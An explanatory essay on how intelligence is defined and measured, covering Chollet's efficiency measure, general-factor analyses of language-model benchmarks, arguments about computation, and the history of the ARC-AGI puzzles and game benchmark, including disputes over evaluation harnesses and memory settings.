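François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is "merely the output of the process of intelligence". Developers can make a system skilled without making it very intelligent, either by building in knowledge, as with Deep Blue's 8,000 features, or by supplying practice, as with AlphaZero's 44 million games. With enough of either, a system can excel at one task and still fail at a slightly different one. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew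 at the start and how much experience it needed.

His formula also weights each task by its value and each course of training by its probability. Without those weights it is roughly

$$I = \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts learning, and experience is the relevant information it gets while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't supply. If the test only repeats the training examples, the difficulty is zero, so a program that has memorised its training images gets no credit for recognising them. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the idea more simply, as the speed of learning a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required.

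Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game. Both start with 1 unit of relevant knowledge, but the first needs 3 units of experience and the second needs 39. If the generalisation difficulty is $D$, they score $D/4$ and $D/40$ on Chollet's measure, so the first counts as ten times as intelligent. A benchmark that measured only their play would give them equal scores.

Nobody can calculate these three quantities for a real system, because Chollet defines them by the lengths of shortest programs, which brings back the problem with $K$. Even a rough estimate is difficult, since no one can list everything a language model had read about card games before its first lesson, or everything evolution has built into a person. Hackett notes that nobody could have measured efficiency fairly even on the early versions of ARC-AGI, the puzzles Chollet designed to test intelligence.

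Chollet proposes using tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, since a developer who expects a task can build in the solution. Hackett argues that this creates a dilemma, because developers who know what kind of task is coming can prepare for it, while those who know nothing about it have no idea what to build. A test designer therefore has to give developers partial information, and no principle determines how much. Language models make this harder because a developer who uses one also benefits from everything in its training data about puzzles and IQ tests.

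Legg and Hutter had already argued against including efficiency in the definition. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is an objection to measuring efficiency by energy or hardware, but Chollet mainly measures it by information. The two definitions are more similar here than they look, because an agent that learns slowly also misses rewards and gets a lower $\Upsilon$.

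They differ more over which tasks should count. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure with no human bias, but theirs depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. Chollet thinks intelligence only makes sense relative to some range of tasks. He chooses the human range, uses people as the standard of comparison, and wants everyone tested to have similar basic knowledge. His range of tasks is also a choice, but it's easy to see and argue about.

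Learning quickly is surely a sign of intelligence, but *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, points out that it may not be the whole of intelligence. A doctor who draws on thirty years of practice to explain baffling symptoms seems to be using intelligence, but Chollet's formula divides by experience, so those thirty years would lower the doctor's score.

### A common factor behind many scores

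Psychologists had the same trouble defining intelligence and found a way to postpone it. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single hidden factor, which he called $g$, lies behind all the scores:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score on test $j$, measured from the average, $g_i$ is the person's general level, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on that level, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. Nobody measures $g$ directly. Instead, factor analysis finds the values of $\lambda$ and $g$ that best account for the correlations between tests.

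In a common version of the method, principal component analysis, the strength of the factor is the share of all the variation in scores that it explains. If every pair among $K$ tests has the same correlation $r$, this share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Five unrelated tests give 20%, and five perfectly correlated ones give 100%. For human test scores the figure is typically 40–60%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated 39 language models as the people and 14 benchmarks as the tests. More than half of the scores were missing, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, a competition mathematics test, a programming test and a set of graduate-level science questions. One factor explained 90% of the variation. Part of this is because newer models are better at nearly everything, so Krakauer subtracted the score expected from each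 model's release date. The average correlation was then 0.71 and the factor explained 77% of the variation, which matches the formula above.

The title refers to a change over time. The factor explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising after a period when they all built bigger models in much the same way. On four of the benchmarks, the figure fell to 64% for the most recent models, but there were only four such models, and a statistical check did not confirm a second factor in any period.

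The evidence for the fall is weak. A correlation of 0.9 between two tests, measured on seven models, has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.99. Krakauer argues that the passage of time can't explain the difference, because there is almost no trend within six months. But the earlier period lasted about a year, and steady improvement during that year would have raised the 92%.

Krakauer also finds that once the general factor is removed, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as a sign that models trade one ability for another. But the method almost guarantees this result, even if no abilities conflict. All five benchmarks depend on the factor about equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so any score above the average has to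 be offset by others below it, and the expected correlation is $-1/(5-1)$, or −0.25. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more interesting, namely competition mathematics with graduate science and school arithmetic with programming.

Larger studies support a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one that explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac in which the common factor explained 65.6%. It also describes an earlier study of only 29 models that found several overlapping factors. The largest, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

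A general factor can summarise test scores without being an ability. In language models, it may partly reflect size, computing power or the amount of training text. It may not even have a single cause, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many small, unrelated abilities can produce a general factor if the tests draw on overlapping sets of them. Suppose there are 100 independent skills and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, which gives them a correlation of about 0.6. On five such tests, the general factor would explain 68% of the variation, although none of the skills is a general ability.

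Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Making Intelligence*, object that factor analysis can't decide what counts as intelligence, because somebody has to choose the tests first. They add that "intelligence" is a term of praise as well as a description, so the choice reflects what people value. In human testing, though, the exact selection seems to matter little, at least among the tests psychologists would consider. Krakauer cites research in which independently designed collections of tests gave general factors that correlated above 0.95.

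It's unclear whether this reassurance carries over to AI. Hackett distinguishes a target, the property we care about, from a probe, something measurable that correlates with it. An IQ test can work as a probe because nobody designs people to pass it. Language model developers do aim at particular benchmarks, often many at once. A developer who prepared a model for all five of Krakauer's tests would raise its general factor without necessarily making it better at anything else.

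### Is intelligence a kind of computation?

The Legg-Hutter measure considers only what an agent does, not how it does it. John McCarthy defined intelligence slightly more narrowly, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Richard Sutton has adopted this definition, which suits his bitter lesson because it centres on goals and computation and doesn't mention human-like thought.

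The word "computational" separates intelligence from other things that help people get what they want. A person might open a safe by working out the combination or by using a crowbar, but the crowbar doesn't make the person more intelligent. This line is harder to draw for an AI system. Krakauer thinks intelligence belongs to an individual together with its tools, and compares testing a model without tools to forbidding a literate person to write anything down. On that view, part of the harness belongs to the intelligence being tested.

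In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued against purely behavioural definitions of intelligence by describing an imaginary machine. Its builders write and store every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and gives the next line. It would pass Turing's test, or any other test of limited length, but it seems to have no intelligence of its own, because its builders did all the thinking when they wrote the replies.

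Legg and Hutter reply that if a machine succeeds in a huge range of environments, it doesn't matter to them whether it uses a clever algorithm or a very large table. They could hardly say otherwise, because Leike and Hutter prove that a lookup table can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. In Leike and Hutter's version of the measure, rewards in the distant future count for very little, so the table only has to store the right actions for the early steps.

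A more satisfying reply is that the table would be too large to build. If a judge has 1,000 possible remarks at each of 30 turns, the machine needs replies for $10^{90}$ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Any machine that fits in a building and passes a test this long must produce its answers from something much more compact. David Dowe and Alan Hájek suggested explicitly requiring such compression in Turing's test. Chollet's definition also excludes the table, because the table's builders supplied the whole solution in advance and it never learned anything. None of this helps with a short fixed test, because its answers fit easily on a disk.

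In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues accepted that human cognition may be a form of computation, but argued that a machine that behaves intelligently may not explain how people think. Many different programs can give the same answers, so matching people's answers doesn't reveal which program people use. They also offered a mathematical proof that learning to behave like a person from examples is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows impossibly fast as situations become more complex. They concluded that today's systems can only be poor imitations of human cognition.

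The proof rules out only a method that is guaranteed to work whatever pattern the behaviour follows. Human behaviour follows particular patterns, which may be much easier to learn, and language models already predict what people write far better than chance. The argument about matching answers doesn't depend on the proof, and it is consistent with results from ImageNet networks, which kept getting better at recognising objects after their fit to the monkey brain had stopped improving.

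Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that general intelligence is impossible for any machine, though they are materialists. In their view, a computer can only run mathematical models, and nobody can build an adequate model of a system as complex as a person in a changing environment. They reject the usual objection that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. The simulation would need the exact starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, which they say nobody could ever measure.

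This is a good argument against trying to copy a brain particle by particle, but AI developers don't plan to do that. They trained language models to write without having a model of how people write, and brains evolved without anyone having a model of intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need to show that learning can't succeed either. They rely on the idea of a non-ergodic process, in which the average over one long history differs from the average over many possible histories. One of their examples is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a $100 stake has an expected value of about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents left. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic in far more complicated ways, so past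 data can't prepare a machine for the future.

But a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to learn. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average over both possibilities is 50%, but the share of heads in any single run settles at either 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's definition. Yet a simple program can identify the coin after a few tosses and then predict about 90% of the remaining tosses correctly. Learning fails when the future differs from the past in ways the past gives no hint of, and this is true for people as well as programs.

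Landgrebe and Smith say that people can still respond well to such situations without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. If people can do this, at least one kind of physical system can, and Landgrebe and Smith would need to show why no artificial one could. They concede that flawed benchmarks are not evidence that machine intelligence is impossible, but they predict that machines will fail on sequences of text absent from their training material. The recent AI proofs of open conjectures count against this prediction. Mathematics has fixed rules, however, so the proofs are weaker evidence about the open-ended conversations and shifting social situations that Landgrebe and Smith mainly have in mind.

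## ARC-AGI: three tests of novelty and how each was beaten

Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure of intelligence for a real system, but the paper that proposed it also introduced a test based on the same idea. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), is a set of puzzles that each follow a different rule, so neither a program nor its builders can learn the rules in advance. People find most of the puzzles easy, but for about four years language models failed nearly all of them.

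By December 2026, AI systems had beaten this test and two harder successors. On the latest, ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in about six months. But the model that scored 99.9% got only 62.7% when the software around it deleted its private reasoning after every move.

### One rule per puzzle

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented example, in which 0 is an empty cell and the other digits are colours:

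```
         Example 1     Example 2     Test

Input    3 0 0 0       0 0 0 6       0 5 0 0
         0 5 5 0       5 0 0 0       0 5 5 0
         0 5 0 0       5 5 5 0       2 0 0 0

Output   0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0       ?
         0 3 3 0       6 0 0 0
         0 3 0 0       6 6 6 0
```

The grey shape (5) takes the colour of the single loose cell, and that cell disappears. The answer is the same shape in red (2), with the bottom row empty. People see the grid as coloured squares, while a language model usually gets it as digits. The rules rely only on "core knowledge", ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry that nearly everyone has without schooling.

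ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but usually combines several rules in one puzzle. In our example, the shape might also move towards the loose cell, and flip over if that cell is red. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, runs a yearly contest called the ARC Prize.

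### From 20% to 91%

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning entry solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by program search. Its builders wrote a library of simple operations, such as "rotate", "crop" and "recolour", and a computer tried combinations until one turned every example input into its output. Our puzzle needs only two operations. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 two-step programs to try, but 10 billion five-step ones, so the search runs out of time when a puzzle combines several rules. According to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, the makers of ARC-AGI-2 also removed every puzzle that this kind of brute-force search could solve.

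In the 2024 contest the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%, as ARC Prize (2024) reports. Only teams that publish their code can win prizes, and the winning team scored 53.5%. The new method was test-time training. A network's weights normally stay fixed once training is over, but here the system keeps training during the test, using the puzzle in front of it. It hides the output of one example and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to predict it from the other examples, and does this for each example in turn:

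$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i \mid \text{the other pairs}),\; y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and output of example $i$, and $\ell$ is the error. Two or three examples are very little to learn from, so the system also rotates, reflects and recolours them. A grid has eight orientations if we count reflections, so three examples become 24 before any recolouring.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Like o1, o3 reasons at length before it answers. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), says scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3's hidden set had only 100 puzzles. With so few, luck could easily move the score by about four points, but it couldn't account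 for the 70-point gain over GPT-4o.

ARC-AGI-2 brought scores back down. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won the 2025 contest with 24.03%. Their method used test-time training on a fairly small model already trained on artificial puzzles, and it cost $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

A year later, four teams scored above 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen came first in the 4 December results with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the puzzles were hidden. ARC Prize's rules don't allow contest systems internet access, so they can't send the puzzles to GPT or Claude.

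*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It uses an open-weight Qwen model, compressed to run on four graphics processors. Several copies of the model separately write candidate programs for transforming the grids and test them on the examples, then another copy inspects the results and revises the answers. Like the winning entry of 2020, the system searches for programs, but a language model now suggests which ones to try. Frieder credits the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

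### Did the puzzles detect reasoning or reward practice?

The foundation says that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to precisely identify the arrival of AI reasoning. Its evidence is how scores changed over time. Between 2019 and 2024, developers made language models vastly bigger and scores on most tests rose, but scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed close to zero until models began to reason at length before answering. Models without this ability still did poorly in March 2026.

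That is decent evidence, with two complications. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, so practice may explain part of the jump. And the contest winners had just reached 53.5% by training at test time, so a high score did not require a reasoning model like o3. In both methods, the system works on the particular puzzle before answering, either by changing its weights or by writing out ideas and checking them. The test seems to have detected this kind of adaptation. The word "only" is harder to accept, since it makes a claim about every other benchmark as well.

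The foundation also thinks the leading models later learned the format of the first two versions. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. But the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those digits.

Developers could have done much more than let a model read about the puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a loop in which a model invents new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions with a program and trains on the reasoning that worked. After a few million puzzles, a hidden one would rarely differ much from those the model had practised. The foundation believes that this kind of training on the test task happened, "either incidentally or intentionally".

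The colour code shows that Gemini had been exposed to ARC-AGI material, but it is weak evidence of practice on that scale, because a model could learn the code from any public program that displays the puzzles. A better test would give every model the same practice first, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did for MMLU. Replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols would also help, since only a model that had learned the rules of the puzzles, rather than relying on their format, should still be able to solve them.

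Both claims could be true, because the first is mainly about 2024 and the second is about later models. If so, we can learn more from the sudden jump than from the high scores that followed it. The foundation concluded that hidden tasks should differ from the published examples in kind, not just in their details.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are for testing companies' models, and 55 are for the contest. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win.

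In the game s5i5, for example, the screen shows coloured mechanisms and the controls that operate them. One control lengthens a mechanism, another shortens one, and another rotates something. The player has to find this out by clicking, then work out which arrangement completes the level. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

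The designers checked that the games were different by trying to write one program that solved two of them. If that program was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together, the games were probably too similar. This practical test is related to the shortest-program idea behind Legg and Hutter's measure. The designers also wanted a player making random moves to pass a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but they tolerated some lucky wins on the first level.

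A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the level earns

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. (The paper describes the maximum for a level as 115%, but this formula allows 132%.) Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5:

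$$E = \frac{S_1 + 2S_2 + 3S_3 + 4S_4 + 5S_5}{15}$$

A model's score on a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completes, so speed on the early levels doesn't make up for missing the last one. If a model matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on levels 3 and 4, and never finishes level 5, it scores (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15, or 32%, despite completing four of the five levels.

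The human baseline is also more demanding than it sounds. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them completed. "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, which excludes everyone who got stuck.

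A person who finishes every level with 1.5 times the baseline number of actions scores 44%, and one who gives up halfway misses the later levels, which count most. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.50%.

### Forgetting between moves

Early explanations of these low scores focused on faults in the models' reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation found the same kinds of error recurring across 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%.

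OpenAI followed up this analysis by examining the runs of its newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 29 July 2026) attributes much of the model's confusion to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but it had to work out the game again each turn.

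The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 fit, and some games take much longer.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept Sol's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarised a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, fairly close to OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, and its output shrank to about a sixth of what it had been.

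The foundation kept the harness simple because, as *ARC-AGI-3* argues, a score should not measure how much human ingenuity went into the software around a model. A team at Duke University had built a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Such a harness might be very good at games like the ones its builders studied and useless on others.

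Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema that has models write each game's rules as a program and check the program against what happens in play. They reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result, so the total partly reflects luck. The ARC Prize Foundation itself released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

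But these examples don't settle the dispute with OpenAI. The two settings contain no advice about puzzles or games, and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. The foundation's better argument is that a common harness lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with only its own notes.

### Which score measures the model?

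The question became pressing in September 2026, when the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with both arrangements on its semi-private games. The Provider Adapter in this table keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had recommended. The figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
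| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline figure of 99.9% is the best of six runs, but the worst scored 96.7%, so choosing the best made little difference. The amount of reasoning had almost no effect with the adapter but a large effect in the standard harness, where, oddly, a little private reasoning was worse than none. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, much of the standard score depends on where the model writes its reasoning.

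The adapter score is better for comparing models with people, because the human testers kept their memories between moves. It is also a better guide to what a customer would get. The standard score measures only how well a model plays when it must pass everything it has learned to itself in notes. A highly capable system should be good at that too, so the foundation's requirement isn't unreasonable, but it is strange in a comparison with human intelligence.

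Even for ranking companies' models, the standard harness isn't quite neutral, because it may favour a model that puts its plans in its replies over one trained to keep them in private reasoning. In the December results that Faisal reports, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With provider adapters, which let the models remember their reasoning, Astra scored 100% and Gemini 97.5%, cutting the gap between them from about 20 points to 2.5.

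The foundation now reports both scores, which is sensible as long as people don't mix them. The rise from 0.5% in March to 99.9% in September reflects both better models and a better memory. With the standard setup, the best official score for an OpenAI model rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, which is a cleaner comparison and still a very large improvement for two months.

The result doesn't show why Astra improved. OpenAI might have trained it on many invented games in the ARC-AGI-3 style, or its training might have been better in general. The foundation made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics, so practice on close copies of the public games should have helped less than similar practice would have on the grid puzzles.

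### A prediction about efficiency

Before the launch, the foundation thought an AI might eventually solve the games, but expected it to still take many more actions than a person because it would need much more trial and error.

That expectation turned out to be wrong. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says its expectation still holds for brute-force methods, but that the leading models tend either to get lost or, once they understand a game, to need no more actions than people do.

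Some of Astra's advantage may come from the scoring, which counts moves but not thinking time. The human testers had 90-minute sessions and earned $5 for each game they solved, so they had a reason to finish quickly but no particular reason to save moves. For a person, the fastest approach is often to try something and see what happens. A model can instead generate thousands of words of reasoning about a move before making it.

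Astra was also expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted. The foundation points out that this fee mostly pays for people's time, and estimates that the energy a brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

A bigger problem is that the action count starts when the game does, whereas Chollet's formula also accounts for what a system knew beforehand. A model that had practised on a million similar games would score the same as one that had never seen a game, if both used the same number of moves. Astra's result shows that a model can learn an unfamiliar game from very little interaction, given all its earlier training, but not that it needed as little total experience as a person.

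The games are also deterministic, and every level has a definite end. The foundation said at launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was an AGI, and repeated this after Astra's success.

### What Astra wrote in its notes

The replays give some idea of how Astra did it. In the standard harness, Astra decides which notes to carry from one turn to the next, and it used them to build what ARC Prize calls a compact symbolic model of each game. For the game s5i5, it invented a shorthand for plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colour numbers of two mechanisms. It also listed which cell to click for each operation. In wa30, its notes recorded the turn, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing.

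The foundation also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for finding its way. It then added one for combat, one for predicting the guards' patrols, and one for comparing its predictions with what happened. People had no such tools in the human tests, so this run shows what the model and its software can do together.

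Astra's notes probably influence its moves, because the standard harness discards its private reasoning after every move, so a plan that takes many turns must be kept in the visible record or worked out again. But a model might write a plan and choose its moves some other way. A direct test would be to change one coordinate in a note and check whether Astra then clicks in the wrong place.

This partly explains how one kind of intelligent behaviour arises. Astra describes the game as objects and rules, predicts what will happen and corrects the description when the prediction fails. This doesn't explain how the network comes up with a good description in the first place. The foundation also chose these examples because they stood out, and the best scores came with the adapter, where much of the reasoning is hidden even from the foundation.

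### What proved useful elsewhere

Few of the winning methods clearly started with ARC-AGI and spread to other tasks. Long chains of reasoning came from work on language models in general, and the two memory settings were already part of OpenAI's products before they raised its score on the benchmark. The contests gave strong evidence that test-time training helps on tasks with very few examples, but they included only such tasks, so they can't show how useful the method is for other work.

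The best candidate from 2026 is to give a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and let it search that record with code. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize in the contest's paper track for this method. PRO-LONG uses a similar log, and Strands Agents, a general toolkit for building AI agents, has adopted its design. But the toolkit's makers again tested it on ARC-AGI-3, so they have shown that the idea works in other software, not yet that it works on other tasks. Wider use seems likely, because an agent that repairs programs or does research for days also has to find things in a long record.

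According to Faisal, the foundation also thinks this year's AI proofs in mathematics draw on the same planning, memory and exploration as the games. That is plausible, but success at both is not enough to show that they depend on a single ability.

Small systems can evidently solve a good share of these puzzles without training on internet text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 contest, another network trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

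### A solver without a neural network

AlexNot, by Case and Danger, goes further and uses no neural network at all. (The name is a joke about AlexNet.) It looks for the program that best compresses the examples, which roughly means minimising

$$\text{length of the program} + \text{length of the corrections it needs}$$

In our puzzle, "paint the grey shape with the loose cell's colour and erase the loose cell" reproduces both example outputs without any corrections. A program could also store all 24 output cells, but it would be longer and wouldn't help with the test grid. To find short programs, AlexNot randomly changes promising candidates and keeps the better ones, using hand-written pattern detectors to guide its search.

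AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time for each, at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this with the third-best score in the 2025 contest, 12.6%. The comparison somewhat favors AlexNot, because the contest puzzles were secret, while anyone can look at the public ones when writing pattern detectors.

The stronger evidence comes from combining AlexNot with NVARC, the 2025 winner. Together they scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with 24.03% for NVARC alone the year before. The two figures may not come from exactly the same puzzles, but AlexNot probably solved some that NVARC missed. Case and Danger also adapted AlexNot to recover known equations from noisy measurements in physics, the life sciences and business, so the approach works beyond coloured grids.

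AlexNot adds something to the explanation because anyone can read the program it finds and see exactly why it gave its answer, which nobody can do with Astra's weights. AlexNot also shows that searching for a short description is enough to solve roughly one in seven of the public puzzles, provided somebody has supplied suitable building blocks. That condition matters because Chollet's formula counts the pattern detectors as prior knowledge, as it would Deep Blue's chess features.

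Astra's notes and the programs that Schema has models write also use short rules to describe games. This suggests that compact, checkable descriptions are a good way to handle unfamiliar problems, whatever kind of system produces them. But it isn't evidence that Astra or people search for those descriptions the way AlexNot does. Case and Danger don't claim that Astra does, and they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. AlexNot still failed about 87% of the public puzzles, and its programs can't explain how people solve the ones it failed.
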